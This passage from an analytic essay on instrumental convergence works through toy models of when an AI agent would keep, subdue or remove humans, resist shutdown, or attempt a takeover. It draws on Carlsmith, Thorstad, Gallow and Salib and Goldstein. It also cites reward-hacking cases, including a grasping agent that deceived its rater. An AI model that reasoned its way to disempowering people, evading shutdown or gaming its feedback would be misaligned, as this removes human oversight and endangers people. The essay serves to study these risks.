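Suppose the game has at most five rounds. The agent then has six contingency plans: leave safely at once, or play one, two, three, four or five rounds and then stop. Five of the six begin with a round of roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan plays in round one with probability 5/6. The chance of surviving k rounds is (5/6)^k, so the agent's chance of dying, averaged over the six plans, is about one in three. Gallow notes that a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, would take the safe exit more often than a resolute agent,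 which picks a whole plan at the start.

In this game, the bias towards more choices favours the gamble over certain survival. If killing people is like the safe exit, an agent with this bias might prefer to keep living with the danger.

The figure of 5/6 depends heavily on treating every plan as equally likely to be best. With random desires of Gallow's kind, an agent offered a single round would play half the time, because the random draw doesn't make death worse than life. Suppose instead that death is worth 0 to the agent, and that each way of leaving the game alive leads to an outcome worth an independent random amount between 0 and 1. We can also suppose that an agent that survives makes further choices, so that each way out lets it choose its favourite of nine outcomes.

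| Assumptions | Chance of playing in round one |
|---|---|
| Every plan is equally likely to be best | 83% |
| Death is worth 0, each way out leads to one outcome | 55% |
| Death is worth 0, each way out leads to a choice of nine outcomes | 10% |

Even when death is the worst possible result, the agent plays more often than not if it has nothing to choose after leaving. If it does have choices after leaving, it nearly always takes the safe exit. The best of nine outcomes is usually worth close to 1 whichever exit it takes, so the agent gains little by reaching a later exit and loses a lot by dying. The example shows that the action most likely to keep an agent alive isn't always the one that gives it the most later choices, but most agents in most situations need to stay alive to make later choices.

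The difference between allowing choices and guaranteeing them can also work against people. If eliminating humans would give the agent many more choices, the bias would favour trying to do so, even though the attempt might destroy the agent.

### Choice points and reachable outcomes

Thorstad summarises Gallow as saying that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. But Gallow wrote about human extinction, which is only one form of disempowerment, and about choice points, which are not the same as options.

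Suppose people ask a machine twenty yes-or-no questions a day, and the answers affect nothing else. The machine has more than a million ways to answer, but if its goal depends only on how many paperclips it makes, they are all equally good. The questions add to its POWER, the average over goals of how well an agent could do, only if some of those goals concern the answers themselves. Otherwise, counting the questions as a reason to keep people alive would be like counting the dream states in Thorstad's Dreamland as a reason to go there.

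Human choices that do affect the outcome may also add less value for an agent than their number suggests. Suppose an agent values each outcome at an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Alone, it can choose between two outcomes, and the better one is worth 2/3 on average. If it keeps a person around, that person does one of three things at random, and the agent then chooses between two outcomes, with a different pair in each case. More outcomes are possible with the person around, but the agent still chooses between only two, so the better one is still worth 2/3 on average.

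With the person there, the agent has three choice points instead of one, six possible outcomes instead of two, and eight contingency plans instead of two. If all ten plans were equally likely to be best, the agent would keep the person eight times out of ten. But the average value of its position is still 2/3, because whatever the person does, the agent ends up choosing between two outcomes. It prefers to keep the person for only 25 out of every 54 goals (46 per cent), because in this case its bias against leaving things to chance slightly outweighs its bias towards more choices.

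The person would be much more useful if the agent could influence what they did. If it could always get them to do whichever of the three things suited it best, it could reach the best of six outcomes, which is worth 6/7 on average. So other people add to an agent's options mainly when they will help it bring about results it couldn't achieve alone.

### A toy model of keeping people

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from evidence about real systems. An agent can reach nine outcomes on its own. It can reach ten more with the help of willing people, who might give frank advice or work with it on a shared project. People who are free to help can also shut the agent down, and they do so with probability q before it gets its outcome. The agent's utilities for these outcomes, including being shut down, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

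The best of n such outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Without people, the agent can therefore expect 9/10, or 0.90. With people, it can expect 19/20, or 0.95, if they leave it running, and 0.5 if they shut it down. The average is then

(1 − q) × 0.95 + q × 0.5 = 0.95 − 0.45q

This is more than 0.90 if q, the chance that people shut the agent down, is below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On average over goals, the agent does better by keeping people if q is below that threshold and by removing them if q is above it.

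Besides wiping people out or leaving them in charge, the agent could keep them alive and take away only their ability to stop it. Suppose these subdued people still supply five of the ten extra outcomes, perhaps because they will do routine work under pressure but will not give honest opinions. The agent can then reach 14 outcomes with no risk of shutdown, for an average of 14/15, or about 0.933.

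| What the agent does | q = 0.02 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes people | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Keeps people but removes their veto | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Leaves people in power | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.860 |

Leaving people in power is the best of the three only if q is below 1/27, or about 0.037. When q is 0.05, the agent does better by keeping people than by removing them, but better still if they can't shut it down. An agent can therefore have reason to keep people alive as a source of options and still have reason to disempower them.

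The size of this gap depends on how much people would still cooperate if coerced. If subdued people supplied all ten outcomes, leaving them in power would never be the better choice on average. If they supplied none, subduing them would be no better than removing them, and the threshold for leaving them in power would return to 1/9.

These figures are averages over goals, and most individual agents may prefer something different. When q is 1/9, keeping people in power and removing them have the same average value, but keeping them is better for only 36 per cent of goals. In 9 cases out of 19, an agent can reach its favourite outcome alone. People then only add a risk of shutdown, so the agent would rather be without them unless it likes being off even more than that outcome. Agents whose goals do need people gain enough from keeping them to make the two averages equal. Keeping people is better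 for more than half of all goals only if q is below about 0.024.

The result also depends on how much the agent can do by itself. If it can reach n outcomes alone and m more with willing people, keeping them in power is better on average than removing them when

q < 2m / ((n + 1)(n + m − 1))

| Outcomes reachable alone | Extra outcomes with willing people | Keeping people wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|
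| 9 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 9 | 90 | 18.4% |
| 99 | 10 | 0.19% |
| 99 | 990 | 1.8% |

An agent that can reach 99 outcomes on its own expects to get 0.99 of the highest possible utility. Even if people's help gave it eleven times as many outcomes, that figure would rise by less than 0.01. So the more an agent can do alone, the less risk it would accept to keep people's help.

This conclusion follows partly from capping the value of any outcome at 1. If some outcomes that require people could be far better than anything the agent could reach alone, the agent might accept a much higher risk of shutdown. Assuming that the utilities are independent favours keeping people, because each extra outcome is then a fresh chance of something better. If the ten extra outcomes were near copies of outcomes the agent could reach alone, people would add almost nothing, and almost any risk of shutdown would be a reason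 to remove them. In the model, removing people also requires no resources and is certain to succeed, which favours removing them.

### A veto that helps the agent

In the toy model, people shut the agent down at random, so their veto can only lower the agent's average. People might instead use the veto to prevent mistakes, like the operator who switched off the cleaning robot only when the workshop had a fault.

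*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies this possibility with a robot that is unsure what a person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it should act. Switching off is worth 0. For example, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 2, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. If they judge wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2 − 3e, which is better than acting at once if e is less than 1/3.

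The robot has a reason to wait because it shares the person's goal. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility. Suppose instead that the action's value to the robot, again equally likely to be 4 or −2, is unrelated to its value to the person. Then the person allows the action half the time, but the robot learns nothing from that decision about the action's value to itself. Waiting is worth only 0.5 to the robot, compared with 1 for acting at once. An agent with randomly drawn goals would usually be closer to this second case.

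In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person and an assistant receive the same payoff but may observe different things. In one version of the game, which concerns deleting files, giving the person strictly more informative observations makes the assistant defer to them strictly less often. The better information can't lower their expected payoff, but the result means that even an agent that shares people's goals and values their knowledge could consult them less when they know more.

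### What only people could provide

The toy model assumes that ten outcomes require people. *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a request for references posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the name "They Will Need Us" for the view that AI poses little risk because it will always need something that humans have. It distinguishes this view from the economic argument that AI systems would do better by trading with people than by destroying them. Turchin (2017) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* in the hope that any future AI would read it early in its development, and argued that such an AI would have several instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity.

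One argument that removing humans would reduce an agent's options is that humans are a source of information. *AI Needs Us?* argues that complex systems often produce rare but critical events, so no model of humanity could fully replace observing actual humans. An AI that destroyed humanity would lose that chance and might never solve certain problems. The argument assumes a system that wants to learn as much as possible. An agent with a different final goal could reach a point where knowing more about people would no longer affect its decisions.

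As an example of such a decision, a commenter on LessWrong suggested that a superintelligent system might one day meet aliens, and that human history would be one of its few clues to what they might be like. Others replied that the agent could learn more from studying other AI systems or creating new forms of life, and that each further study of people would probably yield less than the one before. Even if the agent could always learn more from people, keeping them would still have to be a better use of resources than any alternative.

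The agent might also get the information without keeping people alive and free. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that it could preserve human brains, store a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged, or occasionally run simulated humans under controlled conditions. A record might be enough to answer questions about the past. It would be less useful for predicting how people would respond to something new, although a good enough simulation could answer some of those questions. The need for information therefore gives people little protection, except perhaps in an early period when an AI could not yet make such records.

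Humans may also add little as collaborators. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* points out that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone, and that doctors with access to an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. If a superintelligent system wanted a range of perspectives, it could design many AI minds that were more varied than people and used less energy. *But why would the AI kill us* compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people care about them. A sufficiently capable AI could replace people too, by rearranging their atoms into something more useful to it.

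This is a strong reply to the idea that the agent needs people to give it more decisions, because artificial minds can also make requests, change their plans and force decisions on their neighbours. In the toy model, substitutes that supplied all ten extra outcomes and never shut the agent down would be worth 0.95, the most that people could be worth.

But a substitute mind independent enough to surprise the agent may also be independent enough to oppose it. An agent that can't control humans' goals might also have trouble controlling the goals of the minds it builds. If the substitutes shut the agent down with probability p, their average value is 0.95 − 0.45p, so replacing people is worthwhile only if p is lower than q. The agent could make the substitutes more docile, but that might reduce the variety that makes them useful.

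*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* also argues that far more scenarios lack a flourishing human civilisation than contain one, and that an AI would keep people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences. The first argument is another count of possibilities, which is weak evidence without some idea of how likely each one is. The second sets too strict a standard if removing people would take effort, because leaving them alone could take fewer resources than replacing them with something better. But people use land, energy and matter, so an agent that wanted all of these for something else would have a continuing reason to replace them.

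### Waiting before an irreversible step

An agent that has not yet killed everyone can still do so later, but it can't easily undo the killing. If waiting had no disadvantages, an agent that was unsure whether it would need people could keep them alive until it knew more.

Suppose the agent can get an outcome worth 0.75 with or without people. It has a one in five chance of later discovering an outcome worth 1 that requires them. If it removes people now, it gets 0.75. If it waits, its expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. The agent therefore has a reason to wait, even though it probably won't need people.

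Now suppose people might shut the agent down while it waits, an outcome worth 0 to it. Waiting is then better only if the chance of shutdown is below 6.25 per cent. The value of waiting depends on the agent still being able to act later. An early system may face the most danger from people when it knows least about what they could do for it.

Economists have studied a similar conflict between firms. In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg (2015) considers two firms that can each make an irreversible investment without knowing how profitable it will be. Uncertainty gives them a reason to wait for good conditions, but the first to invest may enjoy a temporary monopoly. Each therefore has a reason to invest before the other, and at some times neither can safely delay, which can leave both worse off.

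Waiting can keep some of its value even under competition. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) analyses firms that can respond to each other's investments over time. If they follow a simple rule, investing whenever the price reaches a fixed level, competition drives the net value of any investment to zero and eliminates the value of waiting. But the firms can also settle into other patterns of behaviour that preserve some of that value, up to a limit that depends on how much capital they start with. By analogy, the possibility that people might act first does not prove that an agent should strike at once. The analogy is loose, since firms compete for profits and do not usually destroy each other.

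*But why would the AI kill us* gives a reason for an AI to act against people early. If people have just built one superintelligent system, they may be able to build another, which could threaten the first even if people alone could not. The post suggests that taking people apart would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it builds from any system they create next.

This is a good reason for the agent to stop people from building rivals, but it could do that without killing them. For example, it could control the supply of advanced chips or take over the data centres. People would still be there if it later found a use for them, and it could even give them back their power, though they would have no way to regain it themselves. Extinction would rule out both, unless the agent had kept good enough records to recreate people. An agent that wants to avoid irreversible mistakes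 therefore has more reason to avoid killing people than to avoid disempowering them.

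## Whether the gain in options would be worth the cost of a takeover

An agent that would have more options if people couldn't stop it might still leave them in charge. A takeover requires effort, can fail, and may require the agent to do things it dislikes. To predict whether the agent would attempt one, we need to know how it would weigh the extra options against these drawbacks and against what it could get without a takeover.

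### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for concern into six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy, and that make plans and understand what power could do for them.
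2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with great effect, for example by causing over $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
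6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

According to Thorstad, the leading arguments for the third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. Defenders of the third premise argue that it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not help with, and defenders of the fourth argue that power would help agents with many different goals. The fifth premise also depends on instrumental convergence, since a system that sought only a little power would have no reason to disempower everyone.

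Carlsmith's version of the thesis covers only agents that already have faulty goals. If such an agent plans strategically, he expects it by default to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. He allows for exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might have a fault that makes it supply only one of two towns during certain storms, yet never consider hacking into more computers to help it do so. But the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could recognise as useful, and Carlsmith suspects this would be difficult to arrange.

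### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad separates three claims that people make under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

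Bostrom's definition says that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow's billionaire example relied on time and the risk of failure, whereas Thorstad's removes the risk and relies on his other values.

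The second claim doesn't entail the third, because it leaves open how much power an agent would pursue. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to control all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could achieve it.

Carlsmith gives a different explanation of why people seem so moderate. Few people find it worthwhile to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people don't seek power largely because it is hard for them to get. He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Doing so took little effort, and nobody was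 trying to discourage it.

If more capable agents can gain power at less cost, a superintelligent one might pursue much more of it than people do. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that costs fall with intelligence is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This reply is only partly right, because greater ability can make an attempt to gain power quicker and more likely to succeed whatever the agent wants, though it doesn't by itself make the agent mind, for example, robbing someone any less.

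### Does avoiding shutdown presuppose a dangerous goal?

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". He takes their results to support the claim that an agent will probably resist shutdown if it is pursuing goals that would disempower humanity. This claim would help to answer the objection that people could simply switch such an agent off. But it assumes that the agent has such goals, so it can't show that agents are likely to have them.

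The charge is unfair as a criticism of the theorems, because even the versions Thorstad states cover every reward function, including harmless goals like the cleaning robot's.

But Thorstad is right that an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two with their unproved conjecture about gathering resources. Thorstad accepts that this conjecture, if true, would support Goal Pursuit, and also Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if the agents took enough resources.

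Thorstad also mentions that an agent might see disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. Suppose the robot blocks its off switch so that it can finish cleaning. Its operators might cut the power to the building, and if the robot had a way around that too, the authorities might step in. A harmless goal could lead to a serious conflict if the robot responded to each attempt with a stronger countermeasure. However, the robot could give in at any stage, and fighting on would become more dangerous as its opponents grew stronger, so finishing the cleaning would rarely be worth the risk.

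### What the agent has to compare

Carlsmith later decided that his 2021 report had left instrumental convergence too vague. In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sets out what must be true before an AI system would try to seize power. The system must choose its actions by planning, carry out its plans, and consider a takeover as one possible plan. It must also care about results far enough in the future to have time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a programming task might benefit from stealing computing power, but it wouldn't have time to do so.

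Even an agent that meets these conditions would attempt a takeover only if that were its best option overall. Carlsmith compares such an agent to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. She would also have to lie and steal, and if she failed she might be caught. Her decision depends on how she feels about each of these things and how much she likes her present job.

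We can write the comparison as an inequality. The agent attempts a takeover if

p × V + (1 − p) × F − C > N

where

- p is the chance of success;
- V is the value to the agent of the power it would gain;
- F is the value to the agent of a failed attempt;
- C is how much the agent minds what it would have to do, including the effort;
- N is the value of the best it can do without a takeover.

Carlsmith does not assume that agents strictly maximise expected utility, so the formula is a simplification of his account. It also counts C whether or not the attempt succeeds, because an agent would usually have to do the harmful things before it knew the outcome. As long as V is greater than F, we can rearrange the inequality to find the chance of success that the agent needs:

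p > (N + C − F) / (V − F)

Suppose the employee values her present life at 0.6, a successful theft at 0.9 and a failed one at 0.1, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes 0.1 off the value of either attempt. If she has a 50 per cent chance of success, stealing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1, or 0.4, so she keeps her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 75 per cent. If she didn't mind lying and stealing, she would steal at any chance above 62.5 per cent.

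The theorems about options mainly concern V. We can't use them to work out how likely a takeover is to succeed or how much an agent would mind carrying it out. Neither question came up in the toy model of human-provided options, because removing people was certain to succeed and the agent didn't mind doing it.

Carlsmith uses his framework to look for ways to prevent a takeover. People can change an agent's options, for example by making a takeover less likely to succeed, or its motives, for example by making it more reluctant to deceive. He compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks researchers have focused too much on two extremes, agents that people could trust with any amount of power and safeguards that would work however bad an agent's motives were.

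### Modest goals and unbounded goals

An agent that wants one clinic's appointments to run on time for a year might expect to achieve 0.98 of the best possible result by doing its job. If it controlled everything that could disrupt the clinic, it would achieve 1. A failed takeover would get it shut down, which it values at 0. Even if it has no objection to harming people, it will attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 98 per cent. If it dislikes what it would have to do by as little as 0.02 on the same scale, it will never attempt one.

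Bostrom's machine for calculating pi has much more to gain. Suppose it has already found 10⁹ digits, and would find 10¹² by cooperating with people or 10¹⁸ after a takeover. If it values every digit equally, a takeover is worth attempting at a chance of success of about one in a million. At a 1 per cent chance, it would expect about 10¹⁶ digits from an attempt. That is about ten thousand times as many as it could find by cooperating, and its aversion to harmful means would have to outweigh that gain to stop it from trying.

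An open-ended goal does not have to make an agent so reckless. The machine might always want more digits but value each tenfold increase equally. Its utilities are then 9, 12 and 18, so a takeover is worth attempting only if the chance of success is more than one in three.

| Agent | N | V | F | C | Attempts a takeover if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic agent, no aversion to harm | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
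| Clinic agent, slight aversion | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Clinic agent, stronger aversion | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | Never |
| Pi machine, values every digit equally | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 10⁹ | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Pi machine, values each tenfold increase equally | 12 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 33% |

Carlsmith doubts that there is a strong commercial case for AI systems that care about the whole future. Many useful tasks are short, though helping a company grow over five years would require planning further ahead. He also warns that long-term goals could arise by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might interpret this as an instruction to minimise harm even in the distant future.

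### When a takeover is easy

The clinic agent is safe only because a takeover might fail or require something it dislikes. If success is practically certain, the value of failure no longer matters. If the agent also has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that it hardly minds. The inequality then reduces to V > N, which holds for the clinic agent because 1 is more than 0.98.

Carlsmith thinks this explains much of the confidence in older arguments about AI. Those arguments were mostly about a machine with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Such a machine would be close to absolute power in Tarsney's sense. It would take over if it even slightly preferred ruling the world to its best alternative, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence would be enough. For a machine without such an advantage, the argument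 depends on the details of its options and motives, which Carlsmith says the older literature tended to neglect.

A takeover can be easy even if there are few routes to it, though Carlsmith expects easy takeovers often to have many. If the only sure route involved mass killing, an agent with a strong aversion to killing would not take it. If there were many routes, an agent trained not to lie might find a way to mislead people that it did not classify as lying. Carlsmith thinks this problem may be manageable if developers can reliably give an agent many prohibitions, including one against taking over at all. The prohibition on takeover seems the most useful because it applies to every route, whereas an aversion to a particular method only gives the agent a reason to use another.

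Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI improved extremely quickly. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to monitor the new one and improve security. Rival developers might also be close behind. But people would then depend on other powerful systems, which might join a takeover or stop obeying people independently.

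AI systems with different goals would have to share the gains from a joint takeover, which makes it less attractive to each of them. How much less depends on their goals. Suppose the pi machine got only a tenth of the resources and so found 10¹⁷ digits. If it valued every digit equally, it would need about a one in 100,000 chance of success for the takeover to be worthwhile. If it valued each tenfold increase equally, the chance it needed would rise from 33 to 37.5 per cent. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts such an alliance must explain why the systems would choose it over a deal that left some humans with a real share of power.

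### Trade, law and compromise

An agent that wants resources could buy them. People mostly get food, housing and money by working and trading, even though their goals often conflict. They don't need to share values to do this, and criminal law exists partly because their values differ. Anyone who predicts that AI systems would rob or overpower people has to explain why lawful methods would serve those systems worse. Greater intelligence is not enough of an explanation, since police and courts could use AI too.

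Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law makes peaceful dealings between humans and AI systems difficult. AI systems are property, and a company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system therefore expects its owners to switch it off or reprogram it, even if it behaves well. This makes N hardly better than F in the inequality, so an agent with no aversion to harmful means would attempt a takeover even if success were very unlikely. Threats of punishment would do little to deter the agent, because it has almost nothing to lose.

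People who expect this have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, with the AI's listed first.

| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
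| AI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein propose to address the problem by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People might then supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and billions of small bargains could make lasting peace worth more to each side than victory. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would not work, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. They argue that a legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because it would benefit AI systems at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to go on respecting it as AI systems became more capable.

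If trade adds 5 to each side's payoff in the table when both keep the peace, each gets 8, and neither can gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by doing nothing, so trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace only if each trusts the other to keep it too.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses an alternative to containing AI systems that show signs of having different goals from ours. People would give these systems the autonomy they asked for and try to bring them into the legal system. It notes that this approach appears risky.

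Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that even a much more capable agent could gain from bargaining with people. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can solve 100 design problems or inspect 10 sites, while a person can solve one problem or inspect one site. In the time it takes to inspect one site, the AI system could solve 10 design problems, but the person could solve only one. If the AI system gives the person the equivalent of five solved design problems for each inspection, both are better off, even though the AI system is better at both jobs.

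The principle explains why trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than replacing them with machines that use the same land and energy. Salib and Goldstein argue only that human work may keep its value for much longer than many people expect.

Whether trade makes a takeover not worth attempting also depends on how much the agent could get by force. If trade doubled the number of digits the pi machine could find peacefully, and the machine valued every digit equally, it would still need only a two in a million chance of success to justify a takeover. But if peaceful growth eventually gave the machine half of what a takeover would, it would need a chance of about one in two. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous in the long run. Their argument works best for patient agents that expect to keep a large share of those gains.

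A takeover may also become easier over time, because an agent could trade peacefully while it was weak and use its earnings to grow strong enough to stop trading. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that rights would help AI systems to empower themselves, but expect granting rights to be beneficial overall. They also argue that an agent with property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. This requires a state strong enough to collect the fines. Even if the peace lasted, AI systems might lawfully acquire so much that people had little influence left, a form of disempowerment that Bales calls disenfranchisement.

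### How misaligned would the agent have to be?

Many writers expect developers to deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that ordinary misalignment is not enough for a catastrophe. An agent that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to conquer the world. He suggests that the agent would need a more serious fault. It might object far too little to disempowering people (making C too small in the inequality), or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the objection (making V too large).

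Researchers have found many small-scale cases of misalignment. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had that goal. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

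Carlsmith anticipated this kind of reply in 2021. He expected capable systems to understand what people want, because that understanding is useful for almost any task. He thought the hard part was getting a system to pursue what people want for its own sake. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of understanding, and it makes Russell's literal-minded machine less plausible. But it is weaker evidence of how a system would act. In the experiments on models described earlier, agents sometimes agreed to a step and then never took it. Human feedback can also reward the wrong thing. One system that learned to grasp objects from human ratings moved its hand so that it only appeared to the rater to have grasped the object.

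Opinion is divided on how hard it will be for developers to remove undesirable tendencies reliably. Tarsney thinks this is unclear. He mentions an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built from language models are easier to align than those trained by reinforcement learning.

The size of error that would be dangerous also depends on how an agent's values add up. Suppose the tea-loving agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each extra cup of tea as a gain of 0.000001. If the value of tea adds up without limit, more than a billion cups outweigh the loss. If the total value of tea is capped at 1, no amount of tea does. So a slight overvaluation of tea could be harmless in an agent with the cap but catastrophic in one without it that had the means to take over. A strict prohibition on seizing power would protect people from both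 agents, if training could instil it and the agents still obeyed it in situations unlike those in training.
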